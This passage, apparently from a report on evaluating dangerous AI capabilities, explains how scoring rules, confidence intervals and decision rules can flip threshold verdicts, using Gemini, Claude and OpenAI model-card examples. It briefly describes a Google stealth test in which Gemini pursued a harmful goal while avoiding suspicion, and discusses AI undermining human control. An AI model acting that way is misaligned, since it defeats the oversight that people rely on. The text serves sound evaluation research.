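Sampling settings also affect how much retries help. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. Testers who choose a setting for single attempts and then report pass@100 will underestimate what a persistent user could achieve.

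Attempts are not independent when something links them. A server fault can ruin a whole batch of runs, or one run may leave files behind that help the next. In a real attack, the defender may notice a failed attempt and repair the flaw. Testers can avoid some of these problems by starting each run on a fresh machine. If a model carries notes from one run to the next, testers should count the whole sequence as one long attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the cruder error of counting a single program's test cases as separate attempts.

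### Matching the score to the threat

Pass@k is a suitable measure when an attacker can fail unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked. For example, someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer uses only tokens on failed attempts, and a working exploit is obvious. Testers should set k to the number of attempts the attacker could make, because a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts.

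By contrast, a novice trying to repair a failed experiment may not know which of a model's ten different answers is the right one, and each might take weeks to try. Pass@10 would exaggerate the danger, and average success might understate it, because even a novice can discard some bad answers. The best measure is how often novices pick the correct answer.

A model that gets only one chance at an operation needs to be reliable. In tests of stealth, Google asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pursue a harmful goal without raising suspicion, and the model succeeded about 45% of the time on one challenge. If its attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 95% of the time, but it would avoid detection all five times only about 2% of the time.

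Many attacks fall between these cases. Suppose each failure has a chance d of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out. The attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or a failure is detected, so

chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

If the model has a 10% chance of success per attempt and defenders notice 1% of failures, the attacker eventually succeeds 92% of the time. This falls to 53% if defenders notice 10% of failures, and to 10% if they notice every failure.

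Another argument for pass@k is that a model that succeeds occasionally can probably be improved until it succeeds often. Anthropic used this argument to justify a ten-try rule in its 2023 policy. Occasional success is a reasonable warning sign, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after further training. A low pass@10 therefore can't rule out danger from a model that someone steals and trains further.

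The cut-off has to change with the scoring rule. If all tasks are equally hard, a model needs a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to score 50% on pass@10, but a 50% chance to score the same on pass@1. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman criticised Anthropic for scoring single attempts on a software engineering benchmark after planning to allow ten, but acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed.

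### How Google's 0.15 became 0.73

The score Google recalculated was for Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25), a version from March 2025. In the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google gave no results for dangerous capabilities but promised a report on them soon. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Google then reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, with one attempt per task.

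Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, because the other two needed internet access. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a good solution written by a person.

The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives an average score of 0.73 (Stein-Perlman gives it as about 0.72). Google said it had corrected the results, "which were recalculated using METR's methodology". It did not describe the old scoring rule, but it left in a statement that the model achieved, on average, "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance", from which readers can infer something about that rule.

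METR's method gives the model a total time budget for each task and scores it on its best run. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google used this method. Google ran Gemini 3 Pro 24 times on each task for up to two hours, repeatedly drew 16 of the runs at random, and took the highest score in each draw. For one task, Google used the average instead, because the model had no access to its own score and so couldn't have picked its best run.

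One set of runs can produce both published scores. A hypothetical model that scores 0.88 in one run out of ten and 0.07 in the others would average 0.15. In 16 runs, it would have an 81% chance of scoring 0.88 at least once, so its best score would average 0.73.

None of Google's conclusions changed. In the May card, Google marked its critical levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached", although its more detailed answer for acceleration was "Likely no". Google still based that answer on the model's "poor median performance", even though the score it now reported was for the model's best runs.

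The card gave no value for the alert threshold. Google later explained that it had set the threshold above human performance because AI systems do especially well on short tasks that need little context. The model's score was therefore below the threshold under either scoring rule. If Google had set the threshold at 0.5, the recalculation would have triggered an alert without any change in the model. Readers of the May card couldn't tell whether the choice of scoring rule affected the alert.

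The new rule suits this threat better, because a researcher who can measure each run's result will keep the best and discard the rest. But the score should always appear with its time budget, since the same model would score lower with two hours than with 32.

### From tasks to a suite score

After scoring each task, testers have to combine the scores, and how they do this can matter a lot. For the May card, Google ran the same hacking benchmark on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. The May version solved 5, 13 and 4. Google concluded that the two versions performed about equally well. The table applies four scoring rules and an invented cut-off of 45% to these results.

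| Rule | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Every challenge counts equally | 43.8%, below | 45.8%, above |
| Every difficulty level counts equally | 49.2%, above | 47.4%, above |
| Medium challenges count double, hard ones triple | 40.0%, below | 43.0%, below |
| Only hard challenges count | 33.3%, below | 33.3%, below |

The May version is better under two of the rules, worse under one and equal under the last. A plain average depends on how many tasks the developer wrote at each difficulty level. Weights can correct for this, but someone has to choose them and should do so before seeing the results. Counting only the hard tasks prevents easy ones from inflating the score, but leaves few tasks to judge by.

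The number of hard tasks solved also depends on the number of attempts. Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least once, and ran between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the challenge's difficulty. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Comparisons between models are therefore hard to interpret unless each model had the same number of attempts.

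Some tasks may be bottlenecks, steps an attacker can't skip. A developer could require a model to pass all of them before it counts as dangerous. An average score is misleading here because a model that can do four of five necessary steps scores 80% but can't complete the attack. Even a model with an independent 80% chance at each of five steps would complete all five only about a third of the time.

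Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, which put it above the alert threshold. It completed none of 13 new challenges that required a whole attack, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. But Google's critical level concerns how much the model helps an attacker, and a person could take over at the steps where the model fails. The result would be strong evidence that the model was below the critical level if that level concerned attacks without human help.

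### Scoring against people

Many developers convert raw scores into a comparison with people. On RE-Bench, the conversion is

normalised score = (model's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result).

Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 300 seconds, and the reference solution cuts that to 100. A model that cuts it to 150 seconds has saved 150 of the 200 seconds that the reference solution saved, so it scores 0.75. If a better engineer had written a reference solution that took 60 seconds, the same work would score 0.63. The developer can therefore change the score by choosing a different person to compare the model with, much as Anthropic and OpenAI chose different cut-offs from the same group of virologists.

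A model that scores 1 on RE-Bench has matched the reference solution, but not necessarily the best people. Google noted in the May card that Gemini sometimes matched or exceeded the reference solution while remaining "some distance from human experts". People and models also need to be tested under comparable conditions. If the model is scored on the best of 16 runs and the human baseline is an average of single attempts, part of the model's advantage comes from the scoring.

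Developers also choose whether to cap the score on each task. A model that scores 2.5 on one task and 0.2 on four others averages 0.66, but only 0.36 if each score is capped at 1. The cap is sensible when the threshold requires broad ability, because it keeps one very high score from making up for four low ones. It would be a mistake if doing that one task so well could itself cause serious harm.

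### From several evaluations to one verdict

A developer usually runs several evaluations for each danger and has to decide what to conclude when the results conflict. Suppose a model takes four biology tests, each with a cut-off of 50%. It scores 72% on planning, 55% on troubleshooting, 44% on writing protocols and 38% on interpreting results.

| The model counts as above the threshold if | Verdict |
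|---|---|
| Any score reaches its cut-off | Above |
| All scores reach their cut-offs | Below |
| At least half reach their cut-offs | Above |
| More than half reach their cut-offs | Below |
| The average score is at least 50% | Above, at 52% |

The right rule for combining results depends on how the tests relate to the harm. If each test covers a different route to the same harm, one high score should be enough to cross the threshold, as it is for Meta's categories of hacking challenge. If the tests cover steps that are all necessary, the model should have to pass every test. Google applies this reasoning to the risk of AI undermining human control, which it thinks would require a model to have both stealth and an understanding of its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 challenges on stealth and 2 of 11 on understanding its situation, and Google judged that it was not competent enough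 at both.

Often the tests are imperfect measures of the same ability, and choosing how to combine their results means trading off false alarms against missed dangers. Suppose four tests with independent errors each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| At least two alarms | 97.3% | 1.4% |
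| All four alarms | 41.0% | Almost 0% |

Real tests share many of their errors, so requiring two alarms may be a worse compromise than it looks. If the testers write poor prompts, for example, all four scores may be too low, and the first two rules would then miss more dangers than the table shows.

The developer also has to fix the list of tests in advance. If a model must reach the cutoff on every test to cross the threshold, adding one extremely hard test can keep any model below the threshold. If reaching the cutoff on any one test is enough, dropping the test whose cutoff the model is most likely to reach can also keep it below the threshold.

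Experts can allow for these problems by considering how good each test was when they weigh the evidence. For biology, Google makes a "holistic, expert-led decision" based on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and laboratory trials. This is sensible when the evidence is so varied, but as with Anthropic's decision about Sonnet 4, readers can't tell which results mattered most.

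The rules can also change between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then improved significantly on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on another, yet Google placed it below the alert threshold. By then Google had revised its framework, describing the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. Readers would need to see Gemini 3 Pro judged under the old rules as well to tell how much of the change in verdict came from the revision.

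## How many tasks, how much uncertainty, and who bears the burden of proof

Whatever scoring rule testers use, a second test of the same model on similar tasks would probably give a different score. If the first score was close to the cut-off, the difference could change the verdict. A developer therefore has to estimate the margin of error in its score and decide in advance what to conclude if the cut-off falls within that margin.

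### Two kinds of luck

Some of the luck in a test score comes from the choice of tasks. Testers who write twelve hacking challenges could have written hundreds of others, and the twelve may happen to suit the model. The rest comes from the attempts, since a model that solves a task half the time may fail on the scored attempt.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine:

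variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts ÷ K) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. Variance measures spread, and the standard error, the square root of the score's variance, is the typical size of the error in the score. Extra attempts reduce only the effect of variance between attempts, while extra tasks also reduce the effect of variance between tasks.

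In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The variance is then 1/12 between tasks and 1/6 between attempts, which gives these errors:

| Test | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, 1 attempt each | 12 | 14.4 points |
| 12 tasks, 10 attempts each | 120 | 9.1 points |
| 12 tasks, unlimited attempts | Unlimited | 8.3 points |
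| 120 tasks, 1 attempt each | 120 | 4.6 points |

Testers with 120 runs available would halve the error by trying 120 tasks once each instead of twelve tasks ten times each. But good tasks are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. It is easier to reduce the number of attempts per task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* describes a statistical model whose estimates from five attempts per task closely followed those from 80, but the model can't make up for having too few tasks.

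Miller advises testers not to remove the luck in the attempts by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always give its most likely answer. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread of difficulty, the model would then get each question always right or always wrong. The variance between attempts would vanish, but the variance between tasks would triple to 1/4. The score would be as uncertain as with one attempt per task at the original temperature, and further attempts would not reduce that uncertainty.

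The choice of tasks adds uncertainty only if the test is meant to represent a wider set of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). If twelve tasks are the twelve steps of one particular attack, benchmark accuracy is enough, and testers can measure it as precisely as they like by adding attempts. Most capability thresholds describe a general ability, so they require generalized accuracy, which has wider uncertainty intervals. *New Report*, a summary of this work by NIST, the US standards agency, notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

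### Eight out of twelve

Suppose a model solves 8 of 12 tasks, with one attempt at each. Its score is 67%, and a confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit this result. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. A good choice for small sets is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

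In this formula, p is the share of tasks solved and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.667 and n = 12, the middle of the interval is (0.667 + 0.160) ÷ 1.320, or 62.6%. The margin is 1.96 × 0.159 ÷ 1.320, or 23.6 points, so the interval runs from 39% to 86%.

Many testers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on averages of many independent results being roughly normally distributed. Here it gives 40% to 93%. It fails badly at the extremes. If the model solves all twelve tasks, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 76% to 100%.

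Bowyer and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Miller, who recommends standard errors based on the normal approximation. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian ones, which start from an assumption about which rates are plausible, performed well even on small sets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours the Wilson interval, along with the Jeffreys interval, for pass-or-fail results. Bowyer and colleagues do not object to the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but tests of dangerous capabilities are often far smaller.

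A developer should name its method for calculating confidence intervals in advance, because the choice can change whether a result clears a cut-off. For two successes in ten, Anterola and colleagues give an interval of about 3% to 56%, which matches the exact Clopper-Pearson method. That method tends to produce wide intervals. The Wilson method gives 6% to 51% for the same result. If the cut-off were 5%, only the Wilson interval would lie wholly above it.

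### When the model solves nothing

A score of zero looks like the clearest possible evidence of safety. If the model's true success rate is p, it fails n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all twelve tasks in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 22%, so it could still be able to solve more than a fifth of similar tasks. Getting the bound below 5% requires 59 tasks with no successes, and getting it below 1% requires 299. For a model that fails all n tasks, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n.

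Repeating the tasks does not solve this problem. If the model fails ten times at each of twelve tasks, putting all 120 failures into the formula gives a bound of 2.5%. But the model might reliably solve 22% of similar tasks, none of which happened to be among the twelve.

Detecting rare behaviour takes much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would give none on a 520-prompt benchmark 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and ten times as many if the behaviour is ten times rarer. Skilled attackers can get more evidence from less testing. Kaur gives an example, with invented rates, of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as a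 clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts when the rate in question is one in 1,000. But a hundred prompts from one expert, each adapted to the last answer, count as a single trial.

### Questions that come in families

The formulas above assume independent tasks, but testers often write several questions about the same protocol or piece of software. A model that misunderstands the protocol may get them all wrong. Kaur uses a standard correction:

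effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Each family has m questions, and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten on each of ten protocols, so that each protocol is a family and m is 10. If ρ is 0.3, the test gives about as much information as 27 independent questions. It would give as much as 100 if ρ were 0, and only as much as ten if ρ were 1.

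Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. However, Miller's correction needs many families of related questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the families worked at every size. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same concern to planning how precise a test will be.

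Repeated attempts at one task are also correlated. Suppose a model always solves eight of twelve tasks and never solves the other four. With ten attempts at each, it succeeds 80 times in 120. A tester who treats these as 120 independent results gets an interval from 58% to 74% and concludes that the model is above a cut-off of 50%. But the test has only twelve tasks, so the correct interval is still 39% to 86%, which includes the cut-off.

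Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.3% and 3.1%. But users receive responses, and nobody can calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful because Anthropic counted only prompts.

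### Three ways to reach a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual practice as choosing a safety buffer and a "pass condition" on a set of evaluations. A pass condition also has to cover results that are too uncertain to settle the matter. Suppose the cut-off is 50% and the model has solved 8 of 12 tasks. The developer could use any of these rules:

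- Compare the score with the cut-off. The score is 67%, so the model counts as above.
- Require proof of danger, and count the model as above only if the lower end of its interval exceeds the cut-off. The lower end is 39%, so the model counts as below.
- Require proof of safety, and count the model as below only if the upper end of its interval is under the cut-off. The upper end is 86%, so the model counts as above.

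On a test of twelve tasks, ten or more successes prove a model dangerous and two or fewer prove it safe. Three to nine successes prove neither, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. The table shows how often each rule misclassifies a safe model that can solve 30% of such tasks and a dangerous one that can solve 70%.

| Rule | Safe model counts as above | Dangerous model counts as below |
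|---|---|---|
| Compare the score | 12% | 4% |
| Require proof of danger | 0.02% | 75% |
| Require proof of safety | 75% | 0.02% |

The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to write more tasks, because its chance of clearing the safe model rises from 25% with twelve tasks to 86% with 50 and about 99% with 100. If somebody must instead prove danger, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards does best with a tiny test. With three tasks, even a perfect score wouldn't prove danger, because the interval would start at 44%, which is below the threshold.

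The developer must also state whether its confidence level refers to a two-sided interval or a one-sided bound. If a model solves 3 of 12 tasks, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 53%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is 49%, so only the one-sided bound is below a 50% cut-off.

Medical researchers require proof of safety in much this way when they run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is not much worse than the standard one. In advance, they set a margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept and corresponds to an AI developer's cut-off. They declare the new drug non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of that margin. A trial that is too small has a wide interval and will probably fail, so its sponsor can't benefit from a lack of evidence.

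This design prevents researchers from treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers who find no significant uplift test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. It also recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. Anthropic's trial of Claude Sonnet 4 illustrates the problem these steps address. On one reading of its margins, the interval ran from no uplift to more than the company's cut-off, so the same data could support both a report of no significant uplift and a refusal to rule out a dangerous uplift.

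Developers face the same problem when they argue that a new model is no more capable than its predecessor. Miller estimates that, under favourable assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. Google judged two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro about equal on 48 hacking challenges. On assumptions like Miller's, a test of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, even if testers averaged ten attempts at each challenge.

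### What each mistake costs

Which rule is best depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur sets out the standard answer from decision theory, which is to release the model only if

chance it is dangerous × cost of a missed danger ≤ chance it is safe × cost of a needless delay.

Suppose again that dangerous models solve 70% of the tasks and safe ones 30%, and that before the test the model was equally likely to be either. If it solves 4 of 12 tasks, the odds are about 30 to 1 that it is safe. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a delay, the developer should still add the safeguards. If the model solves only three tasks, the odds are about 161 to 1, and the developer can go ahead without them. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad, the developer can go ahead without the safeguards only if the model solves at most one task.

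By the same arithmetic, the odds are 161 to 1 that a model that solves 9 of 12 tasks is dangerous. A developer that requires proof of danger would still count this model as below the cut-off, so that requirement is very hard to defend for catastrophic harms.

Requiring proof of safety also has a drawback: small tests can't show that most safe models are safe, so users of those models will face unnecessary refusals. Developers can reduce this problem by writing more tasks, or by responding to a failed test with a harder test first, as Meta does for cyberattacks. Nobody knows precisely how much harm a wrong decision would do or how likely a model is to be dangerous before it is tested, but a developer that writes down its assumptions lets others check whether its rule follows from them.

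### Many tests, many chances to be wrong

Developers test several versions of a model during training, usually on several evaluations. Suppose a developer tests five versions on four evaluations, and each of the 20 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. In practice, developers test the versions on the same tasks, so the errors are correlated and the chance is lower.

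The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests returns to about 5%. But this also makes each test less likely to detect a real danger, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections and reporting results both with and without them.

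Repeated testing is more worrying when the developer needs only one favourable result. Suppose a model is exactly at the cut-off, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. A developer that may retest with fresh tasks until the model passes has the same 64% chance of clearing it within 20 tries. Adding tasks until the interval falls below the cut-off similarly raises the chance of wrongly clearing the model. Stopping once the estimate is precise enough, as AISI's optstop tool does, is safer because the decision to stop does not depend on whether the model passes.

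If a model has to pass every evaluation, testers don't need to correct for multiple comparisons to protect against missed dangers. A model that is truly above the cut-off on one evaluation must still pass that one, and has at most a 5% chance of doing so. A sensible plan would therefore list every test in advance, require the release version to pass them all, and treat results from earlier versions as possible warnings but never as grounds for clearing a later version. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes questions about how testers handled multiple comparisons and the decision to stop testing.

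### What an interval can't cover

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen and how the attempts turned out, and only if the tasks resemble a random sample of the ones that matter. Kaur points out that a clean test result sets no limit on harm in actual use without an assumption connecting the two. The dangerous requests might be of a kind the test barely includes. When Kaur compared two red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

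Question format can affect a score more than chance does. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that when the test's designers required the models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. The easier format may have hidden real progress from o1 to o3, and a confidence interval around 59% would not have revealed it.

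Weak elicitation lowers the score without widening the interval around it. Testing the elicitation procedure on a model known to have the ability would help expose the problem. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

Leaked test questions usually raise a model's score, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a danger. The exception is when a model has learned from the leaked questions to refuse them or answer them badly.

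The cut-off can also be uncertain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants human baselines to be statistically robust, but OpenAI based one of its biology cut-offs on the top fifth of 12 experts, which is two or three people. Choosing 12 different experts could easily have moved the cut-off by several points. An interval around the model's score doesn't include this error, so the developer has to allow for it in its safety buffer.

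### What the reports give readers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, calls for the number of runs and a confidence interval with its level stated. For full marks, a developer must also state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before the test.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the same virology test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. As a result, readers could not tell from any of the reports whether the model was reliably below expert level. None stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions.

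Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures described how similar results were within a family of prompts.

Statisticians still disagree about the best method. Keller and colleagues favour models that estimate the difficulty of each question. This approach gave narrower intervals in their tests of 22 language models but requires more assumptions. In early 2026, when NIST sought comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Even without agreement, developers could publish the results for each task and mark which tasks belong together, so that readers could apply whichever method they trusted.

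## One set of results, several verdicts

Testers must make all of these choices for the same model, and the effects combine. In an invented example, a developer's policy promises stronger safeguards for any model that "can complete" tasks in a certain dangerous domain, and the developer uses a cut-off of 50% in its report. Testers give the model 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model solves 6 tasks on every attempt, 8 on two of the ten attempts, and 6 on none.

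### From 30% to 70%

The same 200 attempts put the model above the cut-off under some of the four scoring rules and below it under others. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which testers then improve the prompts and tools, and the model solves the middle eight tasks five times in ten and three of the six previously unsolved tasks every time.

| Reading of "can complete" | Calculation | Score | Verdict at 50% |
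|---|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | (6 × 10 + 8 × 2) ÷ 200 | 38% | Below |
| Share of tasks solved on most attempts | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% | Below |
| Pass@5 | (6 + 8 × 0.778) ÷ 20 | 61% | Above |
| Pass@10 | (6 + 8) ÷ 20 | 70% | Above |
| Average success with stronger elicitation | (6 + 8 × 0.5 + 3) ÷ 20 | 65% | Above |

The 0.778 is the estimated pass@5 of a task solved twice in ten attempts, calculated as 1 − C(8,5) ÷ C(10,5), or 1 − 56 ÷ 252. The same method gives a pass@2 of 45% and a pass@3 of 51%, so the verdict changes with the third attempt. A policy that allowed "a few tries" would therefore still be too vague to settle the verdict.

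*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed what being capable at a task means. Someone who uses the average here assumes that a capable model succeeds reliably, while someone who uses pass@10 assumes that one success in ten attempts is enough.

To rule out the capability, the developer also needs an interval around the 38%. If it treats all 200 attempts as independent, the standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200), or 3.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 31% to 45%. The developer could then announce that it had ruled out a rate of 50%.

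But ten attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 software tasks and called a similar assumption of independence "certainly wrong", but added that the estimated success rates could still be right. In the example, too, the 38% estimate is reasonable but the interval is too narrow. Counting each task as one observation gives six scores of 1, eight of 0.2 and six of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.425. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. With only 20 observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 18% to 58% and includes the cut-off.

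If the 20 tasks were the whole domain and not a sample from it, the interval would be roughly 34% to 42%.

### The words that would settle it

The developer could have closed each of these gaps in its policy with a phrase.

| Open choice | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | "Completes at least once in ten attempts", or "completes on more than half of its attempts" |
| Elicitation | "When operated with the tools, budget and skill of" a named kind of attacker |
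| Interval | "Tasks of this kind, of which the test is a sample", or "these 20 tasks" |
| Decision rule | "Unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that the score is below 50%" |

Small differences in a policy's wording can change the model's score. With stronger elicitation, the model solves 8 tasks on exactly half of its attempts at each. If the policy requires success on "more than half" of attempts, the model passes 9 tasks and scores 45%, which is below the cut-off. If it requires "at least half", the model passes 17 and scores 85%.

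### Reporting every defensible reading

Psychologists and statisticians developed a method for this situation. Researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, run the analysis under every combination, and publish all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) named the method and demonstrated it on a study of whether fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who was "dating or involved with only one partner" was single. They reported a statistically significant effect. Steegen and colleagues combined the reasonable options into 120 analyses, and only 7 gave a significant result.

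*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a closely related method. It plots the results in order of size, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one, and then tests whether the whole set could have arisen by chance. The paper's example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 analyses, and only 37 significantly supported the claim. Readers could see that the finding was fragile without first deciding which critic was right.

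The table does the same for the invented model, combining two levels of elicitation, four scoring rules and three decision rules into 24 readings. All the intervals treat each task as one observation.

| Elicitation and scoring rule | Score and 95% interval | Compare the score | Require proof of danger | Require proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, most attempts | 30% (8 to 52) | Below | Below | Above |
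| Usual, average | 38% (18 to 58) | Below | Below | Above |
| Stronger, most attempts | 45% (21 to 69) | Below | Below | Above |
| Usual, pass@5 | 61% (41 to 81) | Above | Below | Above |
| Stronger, average | 65% (48 to 82) | Above | Below | Above |
| Usual, pass@10 | 70% (48 to 92) | Above | Below | Above |
| Stronger, pass@5 | 85% (68 to 100) | Above | Above | Above |
| Stronger, pass@10 | 85% (68 to 100) | Above | Above | Above |

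The model is above the cut-off in 15 readings and below it in 9. Twelve of the 24 readings use the original 200 attempts, and the other twelve require a second round of testing.

### Which choice matters most

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a way to rank choices: for each one, take the option under which a conclusion survives most often and the option under which it survives least often, and subtract. Applied to the verdict "above", this gives the following order:

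1. The decision rule. The model is above the cut-off in all 8 readings that require proof of safety, but in only 2 of the 8 that require proof of danger, a difference of 75 percentage points.
2. The scoring rule. The model is above in 5 of 6 readings with pass@5 or pass@10, but in 2 of 6 when it must succeed on most attempts, a difference of 50 points.
3. Elicitation. The model is above in 9 of 12 readings with stronger elicitation and 6 of 12 without it, a difference of 25 points.
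4. The interval. Treating the attempts behind the average as independent changes only 2 of the 24 verdicts. One moves from above to below and the other from below to above.

Elicitation ranks low partly because many readings were already above the cut-off. It raises the average score by 27 points, nearly as much as the 32 points added by switching from the average to pass@10. If a developer had already chosen to measure average success and compare it directly with the cut-off, the verdict would depend on elicitation.

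The order also depends on the number of tasks. With 200 tasks in the same proportions, the intervals would be much narrower, and the three decision rules would agree in seven of the eight rows. The difference due to the decision rule would shrink from 75 points to about 13, while the difference due to the scoring rule would grow to 83. A larger test could therefore resolve most of the disagreement about the burden of proof, but developers would still need to define "can complete".

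It is hard to guess which analysis choices matter most without doing the calculation. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), the most influential choice was the length of the period studied, which led to a different outcome in 86.3% of the analyses. Even rounding to a different number of digits could change the outcome.

Researchers who know which choice matters can try to remove it. Steegen and colleagues found that much of the variation in the religiosity results came from the ambiguous answer about dating. A clearer question would have reduced the 120 analyses to 40. A developer can do the same by rewriting its threshold. If the invented policy specified pass@10 and proof of safety, only the choice of elicitation would remain, and the model would be above the cut-off either way.

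### What belongs in the table

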